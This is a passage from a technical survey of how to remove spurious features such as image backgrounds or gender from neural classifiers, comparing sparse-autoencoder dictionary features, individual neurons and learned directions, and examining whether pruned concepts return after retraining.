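| 11 | All 50 features, correctly |
| 18 | Many correct features, along with some mixtures |

The layer had twice as many dimensions as features, so there was no superposition. The mixing at a limit of 5 came from the training objective. At that limit, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

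In a smaller experiment, one feature was positively correlated with four others, which were uncorrelated with one another. The autoencoder started from the correct dictionary, and the correct number of active features was 2. Lowering the limit on active features to 1.8 was enough to make the dictionary entry for each of the four features include some of the first feature, but none of the other three. When the correlations were negative, the four entries included a negative amount of the first feature.

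The same incentive applies to birds and backgrounds. In the earlier correlated data, 95% of birds appear on their usual background, and s and c are at right angles. If the autoencoder can use only one dictionary feature per image, a dictionary with separate entries for s and c leaves out one of them on every image of a waterbird on water, which gives an average squared error of 0.475. A dictionary with the single direction (s + c)/√2 reconstructs those images perfectly and makes errors only on the 5% with an unusual combination, so its average squared error is 0.025, 19 times smaller.

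Someone who inspected the images that activate this mixed feature most would see waterbirds on water and might label it "water". Removing it would have these effects, if the encoder measures the activation along the feature's direction:

| Image | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | s + c | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | c | ½c − ½s |
| Landbird on water | s | ½s − ½c |
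| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the removal erases the bird signal along with the water signal. In the second row, it halves the bird signal and adds a negative background signal to an image that had none. A classifier that reads along s would still respond to the background.

If the autoencoder is allowed to use two features per image, separate entries for s and c rebuild every image perfectly, so mixing them has no advantage. Mixing also depends on how strongly the concepts are correlated in the autoencoder's own training data. People usually train dictionaries for language models on broad collections of text, in which many nurses are men and many professors are women. A dictionary trained only on the classifier's biased data would be more likely to mix the two concepts.

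Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most published autoencoders allow too few features to be active at once. In the toy networks, dictionary directions overlapped least when the limit on active features was correct. In a layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active, and the features detected known concepts best at roughly the same number. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, so part of that range may be too low for separating correlated concepts.

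Setting the limit too high seems safer than setting it too low. Autoencoders that started training with a limit of 20 and ended at the correct 11 still learned the right features, while those that started at 2 never fully recovered.

### One concept in several dictionary features

A dictionary can also divide one concept among several features. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In an example adapted from Chanin, one dictionary may have a feature for the letter L, while a larger one has separate features for the capital and lower-case letter. A feature for water might similarly split into features for lakes, rivers and sea. If the three were equally common, removing only the lake feature would leave the background signal in two thirds of the images with water.

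Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that is active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". An autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two for each pig by learning a pig feature that includes the mammal direction and another feature for mammals other than pigs.

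Suppose reeds always appear with water, and let r and s be the directions for reeds and water. After absorption, the dictionary has one entry along s for water without reeds and another along r + s for reeds. Removing the water feature eliminates s from a photograph of open sea, but it changes nothing in a photograph of a reed bed, where that feature is inactive and all of s remains. A test set with few photographs of reeds would therefore make the removal look successful.

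In this example, removing the reed feature as well would do no harm, because reeds are also part of the background. The problem is worse if a core feature absorbs the spurious one. If every pelican in the autoencoder's training data appeared on water, the pelican feature could include the water direction. Keeping the pelican feature would then leave some of the water signal in place, while removing it would destroy useful information about the bird.

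Projecting out the direction of the water feature avoids part of this problem, because it removes s even from images where the encoder does not activate the feature. As usual, it also removes part of any feature that overlaps with s.

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened as dictionary size increased for every type of autoencoder they tested, although only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. They suspect that splitting and absorption explain why larger dictionaries tend to have lower SCR scores.

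### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

A spurious feature can also remain in the reconstruction error, ε(x). SCR adds the original error back after setting the chosen features to zero, so any gender signal in the error remains.

Discarding the error would remove that part of the signal, along with everything else the dictionary missed. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back because such a large change could disrupt the classifier. They discarded the error for RAVEL, which tests whether someone can change one fact in a language model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken there. Adding the error back often lowered one of the RAVEL scores by about 0.02.

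The reconstruction error can be large enough to hide a whole feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that explained 85% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. A background feature that accounted for 2% of the variance could fit entirely within the unexplained 15%.

Rare features are the most likely to be missing from a learned dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some features much more frequent than others. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

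This test is severe because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 19 other active features of strength 1 would disturb a reading by about 0.44. Real layers have many more dimensions, so random directions in them overlap less. But the bias towards frequent features still matters for spurious ones, because a feature can be common in the classifier's training data and rare in the autoencoder's. For example, a hospital's marker on X-rays would be rare in the training data of an autoencoder that learned from ordinary photographs.

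### Benchmarks with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It includes correlated features and hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. With 34 features active on average, the typical disturbance to a reading would be about 0.2, roughly half as large as in the smaller test.

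No type of autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. This agrees with their high SCR scores on Gemma and is another case in which better reconstruction did not mean better features.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this benchmark and paired each dictionary direction with a true one. The average cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Subtracting a direction with a similarity of 0.79 leaves at least 38% of the true feature's squared length, and subtracting one with a similarity of 0.56 leaves at least 69%. Removing the dictionary direction that best matches a spurious feature could therefore leave a substantial part of that feature in place, even without splitting or absorption.

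Chanin also used the benchmark to check SCR itself by comparing each autoencoder's SCR score with how well its directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.65 when the test removed ten features. It fell to −0.31 with 50 features and −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to get lower scores in those tests. Even with ten features, a perfect dictionary built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

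A likely reason is that each spurious concept in this test consisted of one or two true features, so the perfect dictionary requires only one or two removals. The other eight or nine can only do damage. With a worse dictionary, which spreads the concept over ten features, more of the ten removals are useful. Choosing the number of removals for each dictionary on validation data would make the comparison fairer.

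SCR had other problems on real activations. For two of four autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, the score with ten removals fell during training. Chanin recommends against using SCR to compare autoencoders. Researchers still use it, as in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after Chanin's audit.

These problems make small differences between autoencoders unreliable. But all four public autoencoders showed that removing a handful of dictionary features usually recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, so that finding is more reliable.

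### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

A dictionary of random directions should score badly on any test that measures whether a dictionary has found a network's features. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four standard evaluations.

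| Evaluation | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without another (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second and third rows matter most for removing spurious features, because people choose what to remove by reading feature descriptions or checking which features detect the concept. A dictionary can do well on both without learning directions close to the network's own. With more than 70,000 entries, some will track a given concept by chance.

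However, "nearly random" is somewhat misleading, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction 37° towards the feature would raise the similarity to about 0.68, so projecting it out would remove 46% of the feature's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions fixed, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance, and its RAVEL score fell to around 0.6.

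Their evaluations did not include SCR, but Chanin tested it with two cruder controls. One was an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The other kept a trained encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each coefficient was paired with the wrong direction. Both scored about zero on SCR, compared with 0.21 for the intact autoencoder in the same set-up. Shuffling did not affect concept detection or description quality, because those evaluations use only the coefficients.

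A good description or a high detection score is therefore evidence about when a dictionary feature is active. We need a separate test of whether subtracting its direction removes the concept, and SCR does at least provide one. The autoencoders kept near random directions would be a more demanding control for SCR than the ones Chanin used.

### A watermark in every six

A dictionary can sometimes isolate a spurious feature even when that feature correlates with a label. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, added a watermark to every handwritten six in the MNIST training set. They learned a dictionary of small image patterns from the pixels of these contaminated images instead of from a network's activations. They then removed the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark, retrained the classifier,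 and tested it on images in which every digit was equally likely to have the watermark.

For three kinds of watermark, the best results came from removing 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the dictionary, which brought the retrained classifier within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of one trained on clean images. Removing individual pixels worked less well and required removing 5.7 to 9.6% of them. Fourier waves and wavelets, which are fixed patterns not learned from the data, did worse still. For two of the watermarks, removing these patterns did not improve on the contaminated classifier.

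The dictionary probably succeeded despite the perfect correlation because it represented strokes rather than whole digits. The curves in a six also occur in other digits, which had no watermark, so the watermark's correlation with each stroke was far from perfect. The same could help with birds if a dictionary represents beaks and feathers that waterbirds share with landbirds, but not if it has a single feature for "waterbird".

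The task was also easier than most. Schnake and colleagues chose what to remove using a mask of the watermark's exact location, then retrained the classifier. The SCR tests used no such mask and left the classifier's weights unchanged.

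## Evidence that units can be a good enough basis

Units are worth pruning if they work about as well as the alternatives, even when each unit carries more than one feature. Dictionary features also have faults. The failure of neuron pruning on the biographies is weak evidence against units, because no nonlinearity acts separately on the coordinates that Marks and colleagues pruned. Later work tests neurons that should be better candidates for pruning.

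### Small circuits of hidden neurons

The feed-forward block of a transformer maps the residual stream to a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinearity to each hidden neuron, and then uses a linear map, the down-projection, to return to the original width. The language model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of these blocks, each with 14,336 hidden neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many output coordinates it takes to account for the model's behaviour.

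They used the verb-agreement task from Marks and colleagues. The score m is the model's raw score for the correct form minus its raw score for the wrong one. From 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to m, and they took the neurons with the largest contributions as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs, using mean ablation and two measures:

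faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the score with every candidate neuron ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the model cannot do the task without it. Completeness is more relevant to pruning because it measures how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed.

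Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues estimated contributions with the method Marks and colleagues had used, the hidden-neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given input. A circuit of about 200 hidden neurons, out of more than 450,000, then had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. As in the earlier comparison, the dictionary circuits could also include whole error terms, so their size was understated.

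Arora and colleagues use these results to criticize earlier papers' choice of neurons, and the geometry supports them. Each hidden neuron writes to the block's output along one fixed direction. If that direction is random relative to the output's axes, its effective number of units is about 1,365, a third of 4,096. Removing 90% of one hidden neuron's contribution would then require pruning at least 1,100 output coordinates. The hidden layer is also 3.5 times as wide as the output, which leaves more room for separate features, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

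In Gemma-2-2B, the model in which pruning 43 neurons had not reduced reliance on gender, circuits made of hidden neurons were also about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Hidden neurons came close to dictionary features in both that model and the larger Gemma-2-9B.

Some single neurons had effects that a person could predict. Arora and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These examples are hand-picked, and one of the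 six groups did not change the top answer, but they are still good evidence that some single neurons are meaningful.

### What else those neurons do

Ablating neurons that control a behaviour can also remove other features. The 200 neurons for verb agreement might also carry tense or place names, and ablating them would still give a completeness near 0, because the test measured only the choice between two verb forms.

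Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured some of the side effects. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of hidden neurons with the most influence. The task's circuit was the set of neurons that made this top 10% in at least half of the examples. They then set each circuit to zero and calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit.

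The gap was 29.4 percentage points with one attribution method and 26.8 with RelP. For circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, it was only 0.7 and 5.4 points. Hidden neurons were also about as specific as dictionary features. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap was 29.7% of the original accuracy for neurons and 28.3% for features.

However, the neurons in a task's circuit typically made up only about 4% of the influential neurons in a single example. This is a problem for pruning, which removes the same units for every input. Removing the units that most images share would leave part of the spurious feature in place on images where the classifier used other neurons. Dictionary features were only slightly more consistent, so switching to them would not solve this.

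Some of the inconsistency may be noise. A tenth of the hidden neurons is more than 20,000, far more than the verb task needed, so many could have been selected by chance. Also, of all the neurons that either of the two attribution methods selected for a task's circuit, both methods selected only 16%. But neurons were much less consistent than heads and blocks at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried.

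The tasks were also easy to tell apart. Neuron circuits clearly overlapped only for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. A spurious and a core feature serve the same task and often appear in the same input, so they are more likely to share neurons than addition and Boolean logic are. Li and Subramani warn that intervening on circuits is not a precise way to control a model.

Hidden neurons are not always the right units to prune, as one task showed. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". Zeroing the neuron circuit for this task did not change accuracy. Earlier research on GPT-2 had traced the behaviour to attention heads, which would explain why pruning feed-forward neurons had no effect.

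### Changing one fact and keeping the others

A stricter test asks for both halves of the repair at once. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, take the vector that a language model computes for "Paris", replace part of it with the corresponding part of the vector for "Tokyo", and ask the model about Paris. If they have found the part that carries the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. They calculate three scores:

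- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute to which the model now gives Tokyo's answer.
- Isolation is the share of questions about other attributes to which it still gives Paris's answer.
- The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

A low cause score corresponds to residue left after pruning, and a low isolation score to collateral loss. Replacing the whole vector changes every attribute at once, so it can score well on cause but not on isolation, and the average of the two scores should be at most 50%.

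To choose neurons, Huang and colleagues train a mask with a value m_i between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

h′_i = (1 − m_i)h_i + m_i g_i,

where h is the vector for Paris and g the vector for Tokyo. Training adjusts the mask until the model gives the desired answers, penalises the use of many neurons and gradually pushes each value to 0 or 1. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best in the earlier benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, learns a few directions at right angles to one another and swaps only the part of the vector that lies along them.

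Mueller and colleagues included a version of this test in their benchmark, with half of the questions about the target attribute and half about others. The table gives Huang and colleagues' disentanglement scores for Llama-2-7B, at the best layer for each method. The scores for the other two models are Mueller and colleagues' averages over layers and over three city attributes (continent, country and language).

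| Score (%) | Llama-2-7B, new entities | Llama-2-7B, new prompts | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | 47 | 49 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 53 | 54 |
| Dictionary features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 55 | 56 |
| Neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 58 | 60 |
| Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 | 65 | 65 |

Neurons beat dictionary features in every column. On Llama-2-7B the comparison was uneven, because Huang and colleagues chose neurons by trying out swaps but chose dictionary features by whether they helped a linear classifier predict the attribute. The dictionary also replaced the activations with an imperfect reconstruction. Mueller and colleagues removed the difference in selection method by training the same kind of mask on both, and neurons still led by two or three points.

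This is the best evidence that units can be good enough, at least for someone with labelled examples of the concept, who gains nothing from a general-purpose dictionary in these tests. Someone without labels cannot train a mask and would still benefit from dictionary features that a person can read and judge.

The result is surprising because most of these "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, which have no nonlinearity of their own. But a mask can combine hundreds of coordinates, so no single one needs to be meaningful. Principal components are a rotation of the same space, so comparing them with the neurons gives a rough check on whether the original axes matter. They did worse than the neurons. A random rotation would be a better check, because principal components follow the main patterns of variation, which may mix attributes.

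Learned directions did better still. When Huang and colleagues trained both methods on Llama-2-7B for isolation as well as cause, the lead of directions over neurons widened, with neurons scoring 53.7% and 53.9% and directions scoring 60.1% and 65.6%. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report an even larger gap from a later competition based on the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, two new variants of distributed alignment search average about 75% on Llama-3.1-8B, 15 points above neurons. They warn that methods with added nonlinear steps may learn the attribute themselves instead of finding where the model stores it.

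On Llama-2-7B, letting any of the methods swap more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation, the same trade-off as in pruning more units. None of the five supervised methods, two based on neurons and three on directions, could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. If a layer ties a spurious feature this closely to a core one, using directions instead of units will not be enough to separate them.

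### When pruning neurons raised accuracy

Pruning has also improved models in some cases. The premise of Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, is that some neurons push a model towards confident answers for reasons that don't carry over to a new task. They use integrated gradients to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributes to the model's top answer, whether or not it is correct, and average the results over about ten examples. For each layer in turn, they try pruning the most influential 5% of neurons, the top 10%, and so on up to 40%, and keep the one layer and share that give the best accuracy.

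Pruning improved accuracy by 0.6 to 10.3 percentage points in all 18 combinations of three models and six tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random pruning changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points in these tests, which is oddly little if it removed a comparable share of a layer, since removing hundreds of neurons should change at least a few answers. In Llama 2, an older model, pruning raised BoolQ accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set reached 88.8%.

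These neurons are in the feed-forward blocks, where units should work best as a basis, and the method leaves the rest of the network unchanged. So pruning influential units can do more good than harm. However, Ali and colleagues did not identify what the pruning removed. They did not test a named spurious feature or measure whether the models stopped relying on one. If a model answered "yes" too often, for instance, pruning could raise its accuracy just by making it say "yes" less often.

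The selection step also limits how far the result applies to other uses. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers 256 combinations of layer and share, but accuracy on ten examples can take only 11 values. Many combinations must tie, and the choice among them may depend on luck. The examples also came from the same task as the test questions. For a classifier that relies on backgrounds, ten ordinary training images would probably all show birds in their usual places, so selecting for accuracy on them would not favor pruning the background.

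### Reserving a unit during training

Another option is to give a concept its own unit from the start. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this for the colour red. They trained small autoencoders to compress a colour into a vector h of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1, and then rebuild it. On examples labelled red, training added the penalty

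1 − h·v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0),

which is smallest when red lies exactly along the first unit. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough.

Attracting red to the unit did not keep other colours away from it. When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the unit's weights in a four-unit network, the error on red rose by 0.33, about what random guessing would give, but the error on cyan also rose, by 0.34. The network had arranged the hues in a wheel, with cyan opposite red, so the unit apparently represented the two colours with opposite signs.

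They then added a fifth unit and penalties that pushed all colours away from the reserved unit. The penalties were strongest early in training, before the network began to represent red there. Deleting the reserved unit now raised the error on red by 0.34 and left the six other test colours unchanged. These figures come from the most selective of the best networks among 60 training runs. Across all the runs, similarity to red explained 86% of the variation in damage on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the deletion was much less clean in some networks.

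This method builds a network that someone can prune later rather than repairing an existing one. It would also need changes to work on a spurious feature, because a photograph contains both a bird and a background, whereas a colour can be simply red. Pulling the photograph's whole vector onto one unit would leave no room to represent the bird. If most of the labelled water images also showed waterbirds, the reserved unit could end up representing both water and waterbirds. Fraser and Wielopolski list extending the method to transformers as future work and note that residual connections might let a network bypass the reserved unit.

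### Checking a layer before pruning it

Whether units are good enough depends on the layer and the feature, and four checks can help decide.

The easiest check is whether the architecture applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, as it does for the channels of most convolutional networks and the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block. If the layer has no such nonlinearity, it makes sense to move to a layer that does, or to use directions instead of units. A nonlinearity of this kind makes it possible for units to align with features but does not establish that they do.

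A random rotation tests for alignment directly. To apply it to pruning without retraining anything, rotate the activations with a random matrix R, prune the k highest-scoring coordinates, and rotate back:

h′ = RᵀMRh,

where M is a matrix that sets those k coordinates to zero and keeps the others. Later layers receive activations in their usual form, so the only difference from ordinary pruning is the choice of axes. If pruning k units works clearly better than pruning k rotated coordinates, over several random rotations, the units are aligned with the distinction between the spurious and core features. If the two do equally well, the units are no better than arbitrary axes, and a learned direction is likely to do better.

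The effective number of units, N, indicates how many units pruning would have to remove. Calculating it requires an estimate of the spurious feature's direction, ideally made within each class. In a layer of 2,048 units, removing 90% of a random direction takes at least 553 units, but if N is 10, removing nine might be enough. A high N is therefore evidence against pruning, while a low N supports it only if those units carry little of the core feature. Estimating the direction from few images makes N look too high, because noise spreads over all the units. If noise added half as much squared length as the feature, a feature confined to one unit would appear to have an N of about 2.25.

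The most informative check is to look for the best possible choice of units. This requires images in which the spurious feature and the label are independent, split into a training set and a test set. One can train a mask on the training set, much as Huang and colleagues do, so that the classifier keeps recognising birds but stops responding to the background. One can then compare the mask with a direction learned from the same images and with an equal number of random units.

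| Best units | Best direction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Work well | Works well | Units are good enough. If an earlier attempt at pruning failed, the ranking was at fault. |
| Work poorly | Works well | The layer separates the features, but not along its units. |
| Work poorly | Works poorly | The features overlap in this layer, or there are too few images to separate them. |
| Work well | Works poorly | The estimated direction is wrong, or the feature needs more than one. |

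In the Waterbirds tests by Darbinyan and colleagues, DINOv2 fits the second row, because a learned basis came close to the upper bound while selecting units hardly helped. RegNetY is closer to the first row.

A mask that works badly is weaker evidence than one that works well, because training cannot try every combination of units and may miss a good one. Someone with no images of waterbirds on land cannot run this last check, or tell whether either kind of pruning has made the classifier stop relying on the background. They can still examine the architecture, and they can compare units with rotated coordinates if they have another way to score them, such as outlines of the birds.

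## What retraining does after a feature has been removed

People often retrain a network after pruning it to recover lost accuracy. This can repair damaged core features, but it can also restore the spurious feature, especially if the data still contain the correlation that led the network to use it. Experiments have found both outcomes. The result depends on which weights can change and which features help reduce the loss on the retraining data.

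### Location names that came back

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to find and label names in text, then pruned the concept of location names from them. They ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between location words and other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained each model on the same task for up to eight epochs (passes through the data). The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect model.

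| F1 score | Before pruning | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, all names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT, locations only (one run) | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| DistilGPT2, all names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, all names, random half pruned | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its accuracy within two epochs of retraining. But the pruning had not affected locations specifically, since the score for all names fell about as much as the score for locations. In DistilGPT2, pruning a random half of the neurons did more damage than pruning the location neurons. The experiment therefore tests recovery from general damage as much as the return of one concept.

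To locate the concept after retraining, Lo and colleagues measured each neuron's saliency and similarity. Saliency is the neuron's position in the ranking for location words, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. Similarity is the cosine similarity between two averages of word vectors, one for the five words that activated the neuron most before pruning and one for the five that activated it most after retraining.

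In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to have high similarity, which suggests the concept returned in neurons that already held something related. One neuron originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, its top words were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". It now carried some of its old content along with the new, which made it a worse target for a second round of pruning.

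The evidence that related neurons take over is fairly weak, and Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link. When they pruned person names instead, the last two layers had the highest average saliency after retraining, but their average similarity was only 0.11 and 0.04. Saliency is only a ranking, so some neurons will always score 1, no matter how weakly the network represents the concept.

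It is less surprising that the concept returned at all, because the task required the models to label locations. Retraining on biased data similarly favors a spurious feature, because using the feature lowers the training error.

### Keeping one skill and removing another

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) retrained pruned networks only on the skill they wanted to keep. Each input was a string of 24 bits, six of them control bits. Each control bit selected three of the other 18 bits, and the network had to classify the total number of ones in the selected bits as odd or even. The skill to keep used control bits 0, 1 and 2 together, and the skill to remove used control bits 3, 4 and 5 together.

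They measured how much the error on the first skill changed when they removed each neuron, then pruned the neurons whose removal changed it least. Accuracy on that skill fell quickly as they pruned more. Another 1,000 training steps on the same skill restored accuracy even in more heavily pruned networks. This was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived.

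Michaud and colleagues pruned networks as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the skill they wanted to keep. A little training could then often recover some accuracy on the unwanted skill too. In those cases, some neurons mattered for both skills, so pruning could not completely remove one while keeping the other. The overlap varied with the network's width and random starting point, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill for good.

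To separate the skills, they trained the intact network for 10,000 steps on the first skill with an added penalty, the group lasso:

penalty = λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights).

The penalty pulls equally hard on neurons with small and large weights, so it drives whole neurons to zero unless the first skill needs them. This allowed more neurons to be pruned, and the second skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning.

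The method worked because the second skill did not help the network on the training data. On ordinary Waterbirds images, the background helps predict the label, so the same penalty would probably preserve the neurons that detect water. It could even make the classifier rely mainly on those neurons if they predict the label more efficiently than the neurons that detect birds. Removing the background feature this way would require data in which the background does not predict the label.

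Retraining can also hide a poor choice of units. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After enough retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. DistilGPT2 likewise recovered fully from random pruning. High accuracy after retraining is therefore little evidence that someone pruned the right units.

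### Relearning from other data and through new weights

A feature can return even if the retraining data do not contain it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being on. A person can read the clauses from the weights of networks this simple. The researchers erased one clause, fine-tuned the network for up to 60 epochs, and counted the clause as recovered once the network recognised 80% of its examples.

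The study used three erasure methods, none of which was pruning. One trained the network to do worse on the clause, and another subtracted the weight changes that would have strengthened it. After these edits, fine-tuning on only the other clauses restored the erased one in 46% and 83% of cases, respectively. The third method trained a second network to imitate the original on the other clauses. In that network, the missing clause returned only after training on that clause alone.

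The first two methods had barely changed the pattern of weights, and fine-tuning moved the weights back almost exactly along the line of the original edit. Weights for clauses that nobody had tried to erase moved back in the same way, so the reversal was not specific to the erased clause. Zeroing a unit is a more drastic change, but pruning leaves the surviving units unchanged. If they still carry much of the spurious feature, training on apparently harmless data might strengthen it again, though this has yet to be tested on a pruned classifier.

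Freezing a pruned network does not prevent relearning if training adds new weights. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test on an image generator after six methods, including a pruning method called ConceptPrune, had each removed its ability to imitate Van Gogh. The experimenters froze each edited model, added small trainable matrices to its attention layers and trained only those on pictures in Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps of one image each, the erasure score, which falls as a detector finds the style more often, was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ConceptPrune and three of the other methods. Because the models were trained directly on the style, the test shows how easily a removed feature can return under such training, but it does not show that the feature would return by accident.

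### Retraining only the final classifier

SHIFT, which removes dictionary features a person judges irrelevant, gave a very different result on the biographies of professors and nurses. After removing the features, Marks and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the same biased data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 89.0% in Pythia and from 50.0% to 92.9% in Gemma. Classifiers trained on balanced data reached 91.9% and 93.1%.

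The new classifiers' predictions matched gender 52.0% of the time in Pythia and 52.4% in Gemma, close to the 50% expected by chance. The classifiers were therefore about four to five percentage points more accurate when gender suggested the right profession than when it suggested the wrong one. For the original classifiers, this gap was 75 points in Pythia and 64 in Gemma.

The likely reason is that Marks and colleagues kept the language model frozen and the features switched off. The linear classifier could change how it used the activations, but the earlier layers could not learn to represent gender in another way. In the location experiment, the models' surviving neurons could adapt. SHIFT also removed dictionary features instead of neurons, which may have left less of the unwanted signal behind. Retraining all of Pythia's layers with the same features switched off would distinguish between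 these explanations.

After the removal, Gemma's classifier predicted one profession too often, and much of its improvement may have come from correcting this. A new classifier can do so by changing its constant term, without recovering any lost information.

This kind of retraining is also a demanding test of the removal. Gender predicts the profession perfectly in these data, so a new classifier has every incentive to use whatever gender signal remains. In an idealised layer, suppose a removal leaves the bird direction c intact and a fraction r of the background's squared length, at right angles to c. If the training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, with no noise, a linear classifier trained from zero will have weights proportional to

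c + √r s.

The background will then affect the model's score r times as much as the bird does, where r is the residue. With a residue of 36%, the background counts about a third as much as the bird. With no residue, the background has no effect, even though the data are completely biased.

Marks and colleagues report no retrained result for their neuron-pruning comparison. In Pythia, the pruned classifier's predictions still matched gender 73% of the time without retraining, so a retrained classifier would have had plenty of gender signal to use.

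### Retraining with nothing removed

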